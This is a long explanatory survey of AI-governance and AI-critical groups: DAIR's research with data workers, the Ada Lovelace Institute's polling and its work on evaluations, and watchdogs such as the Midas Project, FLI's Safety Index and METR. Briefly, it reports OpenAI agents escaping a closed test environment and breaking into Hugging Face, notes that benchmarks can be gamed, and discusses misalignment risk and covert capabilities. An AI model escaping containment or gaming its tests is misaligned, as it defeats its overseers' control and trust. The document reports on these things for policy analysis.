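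One of them, Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi for the outsourcing company Sama until it laid off 260 moderators in January 2023. In *Content moderation* (2024), Gebrekidan combines her own experience with accounts from more than 15 former colleagues. Moderators had 50 seconds for each post, or 576 posts in an eight-hour shift. The basic wage was $1.50 an hour. They could earn a $100 bonus every three months if their accuracy stayed at 90% or above, so they avoided leaving their chairs even to fetch water. Gebrekidan writes that after about a year most moderators depended on pharmaceutical drugs or other harmful habits to cope with what they had seen.

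Sama raised monthly pay from about 40,000 to 60,000 Kenyan shillings after TIME magazine exposed these conditions. The company also warned staff not to talk to journalists, and moderators say it cut their breaks in retaliation.

An account like Gebrekidan's can show how a small bonus keeps people at their desks, but not how common the distress is. The organisers recruited only people already involved in organising workers, partly because these recruits would know how to handle the risks. They probably had more complaints than most of their colleagues.

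*Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has since filled part of this gap. Its authors include Gebrekidan and Kauna Ibrahim Malgwi, a psychologist and former moderator who also took part in the Inquiry. The paper surveyed 134 African moderators using standard mental-health questionnaires and found that 55% were in severe or moderate-to-severe psychological distress. The rate was 78% among Meta's moderators and 47% among TikTok's. The paper also found that African moderators were doing worse than moderators in other regions.

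The difference between the two companies is hard to interpret. The researchers did not recruit current Meta moderators, in order to protect them. All 49 Meta respondents had therefore left the job, while 44 of the 78 TikTok respondents were still doing it. Former moderators were more distressed than current ones, which might explain part of the gap. Moderators in distress may also have been keener to answer the survey. In interviews, though, moderators described many of the same causes of distress as Gebrekidan's colleagues did, such as low pay, expired work permits and company wellness programmes that did not help.

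Some inquiries led to practical help. While interviewing migrant women who had worked for Sama, Botlhokwa Ranta learned that some were stranded in Nairobi without pay. She and the organisers raised enough money to get 11 of them home. Miceli read a letter from the German moderators aloud in the European Parliament. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan data worker, testified there. The organisers also helped Kenyan workers launch a Data Labelers Association.

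Miceli admits that the project "didn't fix data work or change the AI industry". Outsourcing companies can move faster than their workers can organise. After moderators sued Meta and Sama in Kenya, Meta's new contractor moved its recruitment to Ghana, former moderators told Gebrekidan.

The workers' control over the research also had limits. Miceli worried that each edit she suggested would make a piece easier to read but less honest. One worker supported free-market economics and criticised socialism, which did not fit well with a method taken from Marx. Miceli and colleagues leave open whether such views belong in the project. If workers are really to lead, the project would have to include those views, even though some of the resulting research might be of little use to a union.

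Later inquiries cover TikTok's moderators in London, Apple's outsourced workers in Spain and people in France who worked as human chatbots, according to Data Workers' Inquiry.

### Mapping South Africa's townships

DAIR's other project began with Raesetje Sefala, who grew up in a township in Limpopo province and used to ask her father why black and white families lived so far apart. The apartheid government had forced black, coloured and Indian people out of the cities and into townships on the edges. The South African census still puts townships and rich suburbs in one category, "formal residential". MIT Technology Review's *How satellite images and AI could help fight spatial apartheid* (2024) explains that officials who use the census to allocate public money therefore can't tell the townships from the suburbs.

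Sefala started to map the difference for her master's thesis, which she finished in 2020, before DAIR existed. *Constructing a Visual Dataset to Study the Effects of Spatial Apartheid* (Sefala, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes the finished collection of 6,768 satellite images taken between 2006 and 2017. The researchers labelled the 550 images from 2011 because they had detailed census areas for that year.

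The census did not identify which areas were townships, so the researchers asked ten graduate students who had grown up in the country's nine provinces. Each student went through 1,655 places, often checking with relatives or other people who lived there. A place counted as a township if at least three students said it was one, or if one student did and an outside source such as Wikipedia confirmed it.

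The researchers then trained an image-recognition model to classify every pixel. Their first version got 61% of pixels right but was almost useless, because farmland dominated the images and a model could score well by guessing it often. They therefore also used Cohen's kappa, which measures how far a model improves on chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of pixels the model gets right and pₑ is the share it would get right by chance. Kappa is 0 for a model that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. The first version scored 0.015, so chance alone would have got about 60% of pixels right. The researchers then added the locations of 12.5 million buildings and merged the 12 types of land into four: wealthy, non-wealthy, non-residential and empty. Accuracy rose to 96% and kappa to 0.76.

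The map for 2011 is more reliable than the findings about change. In Gauteng, the province around Johannesburg, Sefala and colleagues estimated that about 60% of the land developed between 2011 and 2017 became wealthy housing and about 30% poorer housing. But by the same method, only about 45% of the area that was wealthy in 2011 was still wealthy in 2017. Rich suburbs seldom disappear that fast, so much of the apparent change is probably error. The researchers had no 2017 labels to check these results against and called them preliminary.

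By January 2024 the Human Sciences Research Council, a South African think tank, was using the data to advise the government on budgets for HIV treatment. Sefala ultimately wants the government to start labelling townships itself. DAIR shares the data on request for non-commercial use only, because insurers, lenders or the police could use a map of poor neighbourhoods against their residents.

Township residents had less control here than the moderators had in Nairobi. Sefala chose the question and the students supplied local knowledge, while most residents seem to have taken part only if a student asked them. Google paid for some of the work through a research award and computing credits, and one author worked at Google Research. This is compatible with Gebru's argument, but suggests that the argument applies to research that threatens a company's business. The "Stochastic Parrots" paper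 criticised a technology at the centre of Google's business, while a map of townships threatens none of its products.

### Criticism of AI hype

Building tools is the smaller part of DAIR's work. Its website lists nine projects that expose harms and counter hype, and six that design alternative technologies. The same page calls AI "seldom the solution". Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and Bender argue against the industry's claims in their book *The AI Con* (2025). DAIR has also published a survey of Europeans who do small online tasks for AI companies, with policy recommendations.

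In a CNN interview in late 2026, Gebru said that talk of future autonomous machines and rivalry between countries draws attention away from existing problems such as discrimination and opaque decisions. DAIR had made a similar argument in its reply to the pause letter. Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reports that Gebru also objected to treating AI mainly as a national security issue, because officials can then remove decisions from public debate. Mellor (2026) reports that she was among the four winners of the Right Livelihood Award on 30 September.

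Her memoir, which she first called *The View from Somewhere*, has not come out yet. Simon & Schuster lists it as *Deep Unlearning*, with an American publication date of 16 February 2027.

### The AI Now Institute

The AI Now Institute shares DAIR's view that a few companies have too much control over AI, but it writes policy programmes for governments. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded it, and its current directors, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, both advised the US Federal Trade Commission under Lina Khan.

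*Artificial Power*, a June 2025 report they wrote with Kate Brennan, argued that campaigners should treat AI as a fight about power rather than progress. It proposed a "zero trust" policy, based on the assumption that companies will not police themselves. Governments would ban the most harmful uses and have independent bodies check AI systems at every stage, from development to use. The report also urged unions to bargain over how employers use AI. The following month, AI Now joined dozens of other groups in backing a *People's AI Action Plan*, a response to the Trump administration's plan.

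Laws like these would reach far more people than the Data Workers' Inquiry can, but they need a government willing to pass them, and the US government has been moving away from such laws. Data workers can organise without waiting for an election. They also know things that would help a regulator write the rules, such as how a 50-second limit affects a moderator's judgement.

### Does DAIR underrate AI?

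People who fear superintelligence think DAIR underrates what AI systems can do, and the record of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper gives them good reason to think so. An institute that expects companies to exaggerate may be slow to notice when one of their claims is true. An official who assumed in 2021 that language models could only imitate the form of language would have had little reason to prepare for agents that break into computers.

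DAIR can reply that most of the harms it studies do not depend on whether AI models understand anything. A moderator in Nairobi whose decisions are used to train a model suffers either way, and a data centre uses the same electricity. This is a good defence of DAIR's research on labour and pollution. It is a weaker defence of calling AI "seldom the solution", which is a claim about how useful the systems are and needs updating as they improve. Gebru's argument for independent research does not depend on that claim. If anything, it gets stronger as models become more capable, because the public then has more need of researchers whom the companies cannot fire.

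Another objection is that companies will build AI anyway, so critics who refuse to help leave all the decisions to people who care less about the harm. DAIR responds partly by building things, like the South African dataset, and by supporting groups that make AI for neglected languages such as Tigrinya. About 7 million people in Ethiopia speak Tigrinya as their first language, according to the MacArthur Foundation. Asmelash Teka Hadgu, a DAIR fellow, co-founded Lesan, a company that translates between Tigrinya, Amharic and English.

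These tools may serve their users well, but they give DAIR no influence over how OpenAI or Google trains its next model. Gebru had already tried to gain that influence from inside Google, where she helped lead the ethics team. More than 2,600 of her colleagues signed the petition against her dismissal, but Google did not reinstate her.

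## The Ada Lovelace Institute and evidence for policymakers

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which works from London and Brussels, addresses the people who could make companies like Google change: ministers, civil servants, regulators and the legislators who question them.

Staff at the Ada Lovelace Institute think officials often regulate AI badly because they lack evidence and workable proposals. Many have to rely on a company's own account of what its system does. The institute's *Strategy 2025-28* (2025) describes society and public services as "often over-reliant on industry accounts of innovation and opportunity". Officials may also have no draft of a rule that fits existing law, and they may not know whether the public would support one. The institute's theory of change is that governments will regulate better if somebody gives them independent evidence, workable legal designs and proof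 of what people want.

PauseAI's leaders also want politicians to know what voters think, but they rely on protests and letters. A march shows how strongly a few hundred people feel, while a good survey covers the many people who would never march but measures poorly how much they care.

### Origins, remit and routes to officials

The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust with a large endowment, created the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018. Its partners included the Royal Society, the Wellcome Trust, the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) and techUK, the technology industry's trade association. The institute describes itself as independent of government and industry, though it has accepted public research money for some projects.

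The Ada Lovelace Institute has a broad mission to make data and AI "work for people and society". Its staff have worked on facial recognition, on contact-tracing apps and vaccine passports during the pandemic, and on the EU's AI Act. Its current strategy concentrates on AI in public services. The institute also promises research on how to make companies manage the risks they create, and on the power of the few companies that dominate the industry.

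Extinction is a minor subject for the Ada Lovelace Institute. Its strategy mentions people who see AI as an existential threat, others who look forward to a tireless digital companion, and others who think AI is a trivial novelty. It says that each view will prove incomplete on its own, and that experts cannot agree whether artificial general intelligence is achievable. This position gives the institute little reason to ask for a ban on superintelligence, and most of its proposals concern systems that people want to sell or use.

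The institute's staff reach officials by answering consultations, briefing civil servants and giving evidence to parliamentary committees. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director, gave evidence to an inquiry into AI and human rights, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The institute also pays lawyers to look for gaps in the law. It commissioned Matthew Ryder KC to lead an independent review of biometric data, which is data taken from people's bodies and behaviour, such as their faces, fingerprints, voices and the way they walk. The review contains ten recommendations, according to the institute.

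The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Strategy 2021–24* (2021) advises intervening while officials are still forming a policy, because changing it afterwards is harder. Doing so takes people who know how policy is made. Matt Davies, who has led the institute's "influencing and engagement strategy" in Britain, previously worked for the Labour Party, according to a staff profile on the AI Now Institute's website, *Matt Davies*.

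### What 72% of people said

The institute publishes surveys partly because ministers often say that regulation must not get ahead of the public. Global Government Forum's *License to build* reports that the institute has drawn on four surveys of about 16,000 people and deeper studies with 400 for its work on AI in public services alone.

The Ada Lovelace Institute carried out its best-known survey, *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), with the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers used a standing panel whose members had been invited to join at random. In autumn 2024 they invited 5,650 panel members to take the survey, and 3,513 (62%) did, including 222 by telephone. This method is much better than an open online poll, although the 62% response rate does not account for people who declined to join the panel.

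The researchers also included extra people with low incomes, people with few digital skills, and Black and Asian people, then weighted the answers to match the population. Police use of facial recognition concerned 39% of the public as a whole, compared with 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people, a difference that a smaller survey could have missed.

The most quoted result is that 72% of respondents said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey. The question was narrower than a headline would suggest, because respondents chose from a list of things that might make them more comfortable with the use of AI and could tick as many as they liked. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), the option in the earlier survey described rules that would ban some uses of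 technology and guide every use of AI.

Ticking that box takes no effort, and it does not show a minister which uses to prohibit. Ticking it is also not the same as asking for a law. People who are already comfortable with AI might leave it empty even though they want tougher rules, and people who tick it may only mean that rules would help.

The ten-point rise is harder to dismiss, because with 3,513 respondents, chance would normally move the 2024 figure by only about a point and a half either way, or a little more after weighting. But the two surveys had different respondents, and the first left out Northern Ireland. The share who wanted a way to appeal against AI decisions also rose, from 59% to 65%, so some of the ten-point rise may come from people ticking more boxes in general. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls such comparisons signs of a trend rather than conclusive evidence.

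Another problem is that people know little about some of the systems. Only 18% had heard of AI that assesses who qualifies for welfare benefits, yet 59% were concerned about it. Most respondents presumably first learned of it from the few lines of description in the questionnaire. Their concern may be justified, but a different description might have produced a different answer.

### The poll of December 2025

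A year later the institute surveyed 1,928 adults about regulation alone. Imogen Parker, an associate director at the institute, reports in *Great (public) expectations* (2025) that 89% called it important that AI is regulated independently, and 1% said it was not at all important. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reported this as 89% support for an independent regulator "equipped with enforcement powers". The survey asked about independence and enforcement powers separately, though most respondents probably do want both, since 89% also backed a power to halt the use of harmful AI.

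The poll improved on the earlier survey by attaching a cost to several statements:

| Statement, shortened | Cost it mentions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should not release AI products until they are proved safe | Slower progress | 89% agreed |
| Some uses of AI should face limits or bans on ethical or social grounds | Lost economic benefit | Almost three-quarters agreed |
| It is important to keep up with other countries on AI | Lighter rules | 38% agreed |
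| The government should give priority to British AI companies | Less powerful products | Under a quarter disagreed |

Support seems to fall when the stated downside grows from a delay to an economic loss, though the statements differ in other ways too. Even the economic loss is vague, and a respondent might reconsider if it meant a longer wait for a cancer scan. People also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, which may inflate support in the first two rows.

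Parker uses the last row as evidence that "sovereignty matters" to the public. It is weak evidence, because people who neither agreed nor disagreed also count as not disagreeing.

Polls that ask different questions about AI can give different impressions of public opinion. In 2024 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, publicised a Public First poll of more than 2,000 British adults. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* reports that people were more likely than not to expect AI to make things better for themselves and for society, though 66% also thought it likely to increase unemployment. These findings don't contradict the institute's, since someone who expects to gain from AI may still want an independent regulator to oversee it. But ministers can choose the poll that suits their policy, and those who want faster adoption can cite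 the optimism while their critics cite the support for regulation.

The same survey can serve opposite purposes. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI*, a paper on how to speed up the adoption of AI, cites the Ada and Turing research for its finding that people feel more positive about clearly defined uses with obvious benefits. *AI Governance*, by the American group Fathom, makes a similar point about polling in general, arguing that ordinary polls find "areas of easy agreement" and that only questions with real trade-offs help a policymaker choose. The Ada Lovelace Institute's polls establish that a British government would not be defying public opinion if it regulated AI, but not that voters would punish one that failed to.

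### The Citizens' Biometrics Council

Deliberation addresses one weakness of polls by giving people time and information before they answer. The institute tried it on biometrics after a survey of 4,109 adults. In that survey, 55% wanted the government to restrict police use of facial recognition and 29% were uncomfortable with the police using it in any circumstance, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *British public want restrictions on the use of facial recognition technology*. The survey did not show which restrictions people would choose once they understood the technology.

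The Citizens' Biometrics Council met between February and October 2020 to decide "what is or isn't OK" in the use of biometrics. The council had 50 members, whom the institute selected to be demographically diverse. The institute had planned for 60 people in two groups, in Bristol and Manchester, according to its slides for the Council of Europe (Ada Lovelace Institute). The pandemic interrupted the workshops, which resumed online in September. Hopkins Van Mil, a firm that specialises in public dialogue, helped design and run them, and experts from government, policing, industry and campaign groups took part.

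The purpose of a diverse membership is to make it more likely that people who have had different experiences with the police, or with passport gates that fail to recognise them, will hear one another's reasons. Fifty people are too few to represent a country statistically, so a count of their votes would mean little.

According to Research Live's *Stronger regulation required for biometrics*, the members' three main recommendations were stronger and clearer regulation of all biometric technologies, a single independent body with the authority to oversee them, and clearer standards for anyone who develops or uses them. Biometric Update's *It’s all about trust when the public discusses biometric surveillance* reports that they also concluded that neither government nor industry had shown it could be trusted to watch the public with such tools.

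The institute could have steered the Council towards its own view. In 2019, before the Council met, it had called on companies to pause sales of facial recognition, and the organiser of a deliberation has some control over the evidence its members hear. Steering is less likely because police and industry speakers took part and the institute appointed an oversight group. The recommendations were also fairly moderate, whereas members who had simply absorbed a campaigner's case might have asked for a ban.

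The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, supported the Council and later consulted it. In late 2022, 30 people representing the Council commented on the ICO's plans for guidance on biometric data. They saw significant progress but doubted that enforcement would work and suggested that it might need new laws, according to Biometric Update's *UK citizens biometrics council says ICO guidance is a step*. In a statement in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the Public* (2023), the ICO said the members' views had "helped us in framing what the law expects organisations to do".

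The regulator's acknowledgement is unusually direct evidence of influence. But guidance only explains existing law. The ICO had no power to make the larger changes the Council wanted, a new regulator and new legislation, which needed ministers and Parliament. In its current strategy, the institute accepts this limit, noting that deliberation requires "institutional backing and political buy-in to succeed".

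The institute has since tried giving members of the public more control. Six community researchers helped design a study of attitudes to AI and analyse its findings, and are listed as co-authors (O'Keeffe, Kambo and colleagues, 2025). This is closer to DAIR's work with data workers, although those workers chose their own questions.

### Can tests show that a model is safe?

In its third kind of work, the institute examines whether institutions and methods can do what governments rely on them to do. The most technical example is *Under the radar?* (2024), which looks at evaluations of foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Governments had begun to treat these evaluations as a main tool of AI safety. A public research programme funded the project.

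Evaluators commonly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* reports that the institute's researchers found that both have technical and practical limits and that developers could game them. For example, training a model on questions like those in a benchmark could raise its score without making it safer. Laboratory tests also miss much of what happens when a hospital or school adds a model to its own software and untrained people use it.

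The researchers concluded that evaluations are useful but cannot establish on their own that a product is safe. Andrew Strait, then an associate director, warned policymakers against basing decisions on evaluations alone. Elliot Jones, a co-author, told the Lawfare podcast that companies and academics "would love regulators to tell them" which evaluations they need. Scientists cannot design a test for acceptable risk until somebody makes the political decision about how much risk is acceptable.

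### Power to stop a release

In a report of 13 July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute assessed the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, and praised its "world-class technical capacity". But the body's testers depend on companies to give them access voluntarily, and their findings do not lead to regulatory action. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute therefore wants a dedicated regulator that could compel companies to give access to their models, set conditions for public release and intervene when harm comes to light.

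Under such a system, a company could not lawfully release its model in Britain unless it met the conditions. Parker calls the principle "safe before sale", and Birtwistle points out that governments already apply it to food, aviation and medicines. It also fits the December 2025 poll, in which 82% of respondents supported mandatory safety testing.

The comparison with medicines is only partly convincing. A drug company tests one product for one condition on patients whose symptoms a doctor can measure, but a foundation model has thousands of uses, many of them still unknown when the regulator has to decide. If evaluations cannot establish safety, as the institute found in 2024, a regulator that relied on them would sometimes approve dangerous models and block harmless ones. The institute's answer seems to be the third power, intervention after release, which would let a regulator correct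 mistakes the tests missed.

That works for a model that gives bad medical advice, but much less well for irreversible harm. A rule about public release would also not cover a system that a company keeps for itself. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from a closed test environment, so conditions on release would not have stopped them. Compulsory access might have let British testers examine such agents earlier, but only if the law covered models in internal use and an American company obeyed it.

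Companies could also respond by launching later in Britain, or not at all. The voluntary system avoids that danger and probably encourages companies to speak more frankly with the testers. But a company can withdraw its cooperation just when the testers find something serious. A separate regulator might preserve some of the frankness, because the testers would not impose the penalties themselves.

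### Asking whether AI and its rules work

In its May 2026 report *Measuring Up*, the institute warned that government officials were writing principles, frameworks and voluntary commitments for AI in public services without finding out whether they had any effect (Horton, 2026, *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*). For instance, a department may require staff to fill in a risk assessment but never check whether it changed any purchases.

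The institute's researchers have been just as sceptical about promises of higher productivity. They found that some studies rely on language models to judge which tasks language models can do, and others on workers' estimates of the time they have saved. Studies that find large gains get more attention than those that find none, and AI companies fund some of the research. The institute wants researchers to report ranges and uncertainty, according to Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings*.

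This criticism matters to the debate over regulation because British ministers have justified light regulation mainly by the growth that AI is supposed to bring. Weak forecasts of that growth would undermine the case for delaying regulation, but they would not show that AI has little economic effect. Studies of this kind also go out of date quickly as models improve.

### Similar institutes elsewhere

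AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit with offices in Berlin and Zurich, shares many of the Ada Lovelace Institute's concerns but works more like an investigative newsroom and campaigns more openly. It asked volunteers to install a browser add-on that recorded what Instagram showed them, so its researchers could study the platform without permission from Facebook, Instagram's owner. AlgorithmWatch ended the project in 2021 after what it described as a threat from Facebook. An investigation like this can expose a specific practice at one company, which attracts more attention than a report on regulatory gaps but also provokes more resistance.

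Data & Society, in New York, is closer to a university department. Its social scientists often spend long periods with the people who build, use or live under automated systems, and describe how the systems change their work and relationships. Their research can change how officials understand a problem, but it seldom includes draft rules. The AI Now Institute does propose rules, but it is more openly political than the Ada Lovelace Institute.

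### Easy to ignore, ready when needed

Ministers can welcome the institute's research without acting on it. A report does not put them under the kind of pressure that a crowd outside Downing Street or a by-election defeat can. Labour promised binding regulation of the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election. Eighteen months later, with the institute's 72% figure widely known, it had not proposed a bill. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

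Defenders of the institute's method reply that governments usually act in a hurry, after a scandal or a change of leader, and use whatever proposals are ready. They argue that a report ignored at first may therefore still be useful later, when officials have no time to do the research themselves. The ICO's guidance supports this argument on a small scale, because the Council's work was already available when the regulator decided to write the guidance.

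The institute's influence is less clear in a parliamentary report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The report, published in September 2026, called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. It said that responsibility for preventing harm should lie with "those who are best able to do so". The institute had put almost the same principle in its strategy a year earlier, and Birtwistle had given evidence to the inquiry. But the committee also received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings, and lawyers have long argued for giving responsibility to those best able to prevent harm. The committee may therefore have reached the principle without the institute's influence.

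The reply also assumes that ministers will eventually want to act. The institute has little power to bring that about and depends on others to do it, including campaigners whose demands it does not share. PauseAI's leaders list political will and a technical plan as separate conditions for a pause, and ordinary regulation also needs both. ControlAI has already written a bill to ban superintelligence. If protests or a disaster persuade a British government to legislate, officials in a hurry would have to choose between that bill and the institute's proposals for a regulator for products on sale.

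## Groups that monitor AI companies

The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a regulator that can compel AI companies to act. For now, even where laws on frontier AI exist, they often leave companies to write their own safety plans, and watchdogs try to hold the companies to those plans.

A company benefits from a promise as soon as it makes one, for example through good publicity. The promise becomes a burden only later, when keeping it would delay a product. If nobody has kept the exact wording, the company can drop the promise quietly. A watchdog therefore records the promise, compares it with what the company does and publishes any breach. Publicity alone may do a company very little harm, so the watchdog also needs somebody with more influence to take up the matter, such as an attorney general who sues or politicians who write an open letter, as British politicians did to Google DeepMind in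 August 2025. But a company that expects to be caught can also promise less.

### The Midas Project and public documents

The Midas Project monitors leading AI companies and tracks changes to their safety policies in the Watchtower section of its website. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee in October 2025, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025).

Its best-known work is the OpenAI Files, a 50-page report produced with another non-profit, the Tech Oversight Project. NASCUS's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ Push for Oversight in the Race to AGI* describes it as a collection of "documented concerns" about OpenAI's governance, leaders and culture, with proposals for improvement. Such a collection saves journalists and prosecutors a lot of reading, but it is limited to what insiders have disclosed.

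Until recently, a company that broke its own safety plan risked little more than bad publicity. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required frontier developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer that violates its plan can be fined.

In February the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking this law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high". According to AllMind's *OpenAI appears to have violated California’s AI safety law*, the Midas Project said OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards its plan required at that level, while OpenAI said this model did not need them. The Midas Project replied that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

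Johnston told Fortune (2026) that the alleged breach was "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company may choose its own plan and change it, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. The penalty could reach millions of dollars. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but by early December it did not appear to have announced a decision on the accusation.

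An outsider could make this accusation only because OpenAI had published both a risk rating and a plan that attached safeguards to it. With a vaguer plan, Johnston would have had nothing to compare. The law makes breaches more expensive, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove any wording that a watchdog could use against it.

### A petition over OpenAI's charitable assets

Other non-profits have complained under charity law. OpenAI began as a charity, and Californian law requires a charity to protect its assets and use them for its stated purpose. Before OpenAI completed its corporate restructuring, a coalition of non-profit, labour and philanthropic leaders petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* argued that OpenAI could no longer protect its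 charitable assets, and asked Bonta to sue. According to *A new petition against OpenAI has been filed to the California AG*, the petitioners accused OpenAI of letting private interests, particularly Microsoft, profit from a public good.

OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. Bonta did not go to court to stop it, though he said he had won concessions on safety and on the use of the charity's assets. He already had a duty to protect those assets, so it is hard to say how much difference the petition made. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the OpenAI Foundation shares all but one of its board members with the company. The foundation is also not required to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year.

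The Center for AI and Digital Policy had even less success with its 2023 complaint, which asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop OpenAI from releasing new GPT models, since OpenAI has kept releasing them.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

On the evening of 19 August 2025, Johnston's roommate messaged him that a man was knocking on their door with legal documents, which were a subpoena from OpenAI to the Midas Project. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, a co-sponsor of Senate Bill 53, and separately subpoenaed Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy served Calvin at home as he and his wife sat down to dinner.

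The subpoena asked for any documents about Elon Musk's involvement in founding Encode and any communications with Musk or Mark Zuckerberg, according to an account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #15*. Calvin said no such documents existed. Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that Calvin publicly accused OpenAI of legal intimidation.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied this. He said the subpoenas were part of the company's court battle with Musk and were meant to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. The Decoder reports that he also said it was standard procedure for a sheriff to deliver them. He said OpenAI had never opposed Senate Bill 53 and had only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards.

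Kwon's explanation is easier to accept for Encode than for the Midas Project. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against OpenAI, so OpenAI might reasonably have wondered who was funding it. Johnston said the Midas Project had never spoken to Musk or taken money from him, and that it would have told OpenAI so if asked. He had also said that Musk ran xAI so badly that OpenAI looked saintly in comparison.

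Whatever OpenAI intended, the subpoena had consequences for Johnston, who said insurers refused to cover his organisation because of the news coverage. Watchdogs hope to deter companies from breaking promises, but a company with a large legal department can make criticism expensive, and a group with one employee has much less to spend.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. For each edition, staff gather evidence and an independent panel of experts assesses it (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

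The table gives the overall results from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) and the grades for two of its six areas. Scores use the US grade-point scale, in which an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Score | Summer 2026 | Winter 2025 | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | B- |
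| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | F | D- |

Small differences in letter grades mean little. OpenAI missed the 2.3 points required for a C+ by 0.02, and Meta reached its D+ by the same margin. The differences between areas are more informative. All nine companies did better at sharing information than at existential safety, where none got more than a D+. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing and only four concern existential safety, so a company might improve its grade by publishing more documents without making its models safer. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also warns against treating the scores as certificates of how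 safely a particular model performs.

Max Tegmark said the purpose of the first Index, in 2024, was "not to shame anybody" (quoted in *“Future of Life Institute” AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*). In that edition Anthropic ranked first of six companies, with a C, and the others got a D+ or lower. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since risen to a C. The companies have also become more willing to take part, and five answered the institute's survey for the first time in the winter 2025 edition.

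Bad grades seem to have had less effect on the weaker companies. In December 2025 Meta, DeepSeek and xAI received some of the worst possible grades for existential safety (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*). By July all three had an F.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. This counts against the theory behind the Index, because outsiders had carefully recorded these promises and the companies went back on them anyway.

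An exchange between Calvin and Dario Amodei shows how a company defends such a step. Calvin had published a list of complaints about Anthropic. One was that the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety plan, dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Another was that Anthropic had written a second, weaker framework for legal compliance that placed no binding limits on how it used models internally.

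In a long reply, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of the other matters better but defended both frameworks as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He also wrote that the public benefits from people whose job is to scrutinise AI companies. Calvin got a public explanation from the head of one of the world's most powerful AI companies, which most critics don't, but Anthropic did not restore the old commitment.

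### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, has spent years testing models for Anthropic, OpenAI and others. It works with material that the companies keep secret.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models between February and July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from rud.is, noted that the company had raised its estimate from "very low" to "low" for the risk from "misalignment in high-stakes settings", in which a model acts against its developers' intentions and could do great damage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with a chain of claims, including that the models probably lack "strong covert capabilities", that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that staff have missed, and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the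 remaining ways a model could cause a catastrophe.

METR checked this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the report's internal version, which included material Anthropic had withheld from the public. They called their review "relatively lightweight".

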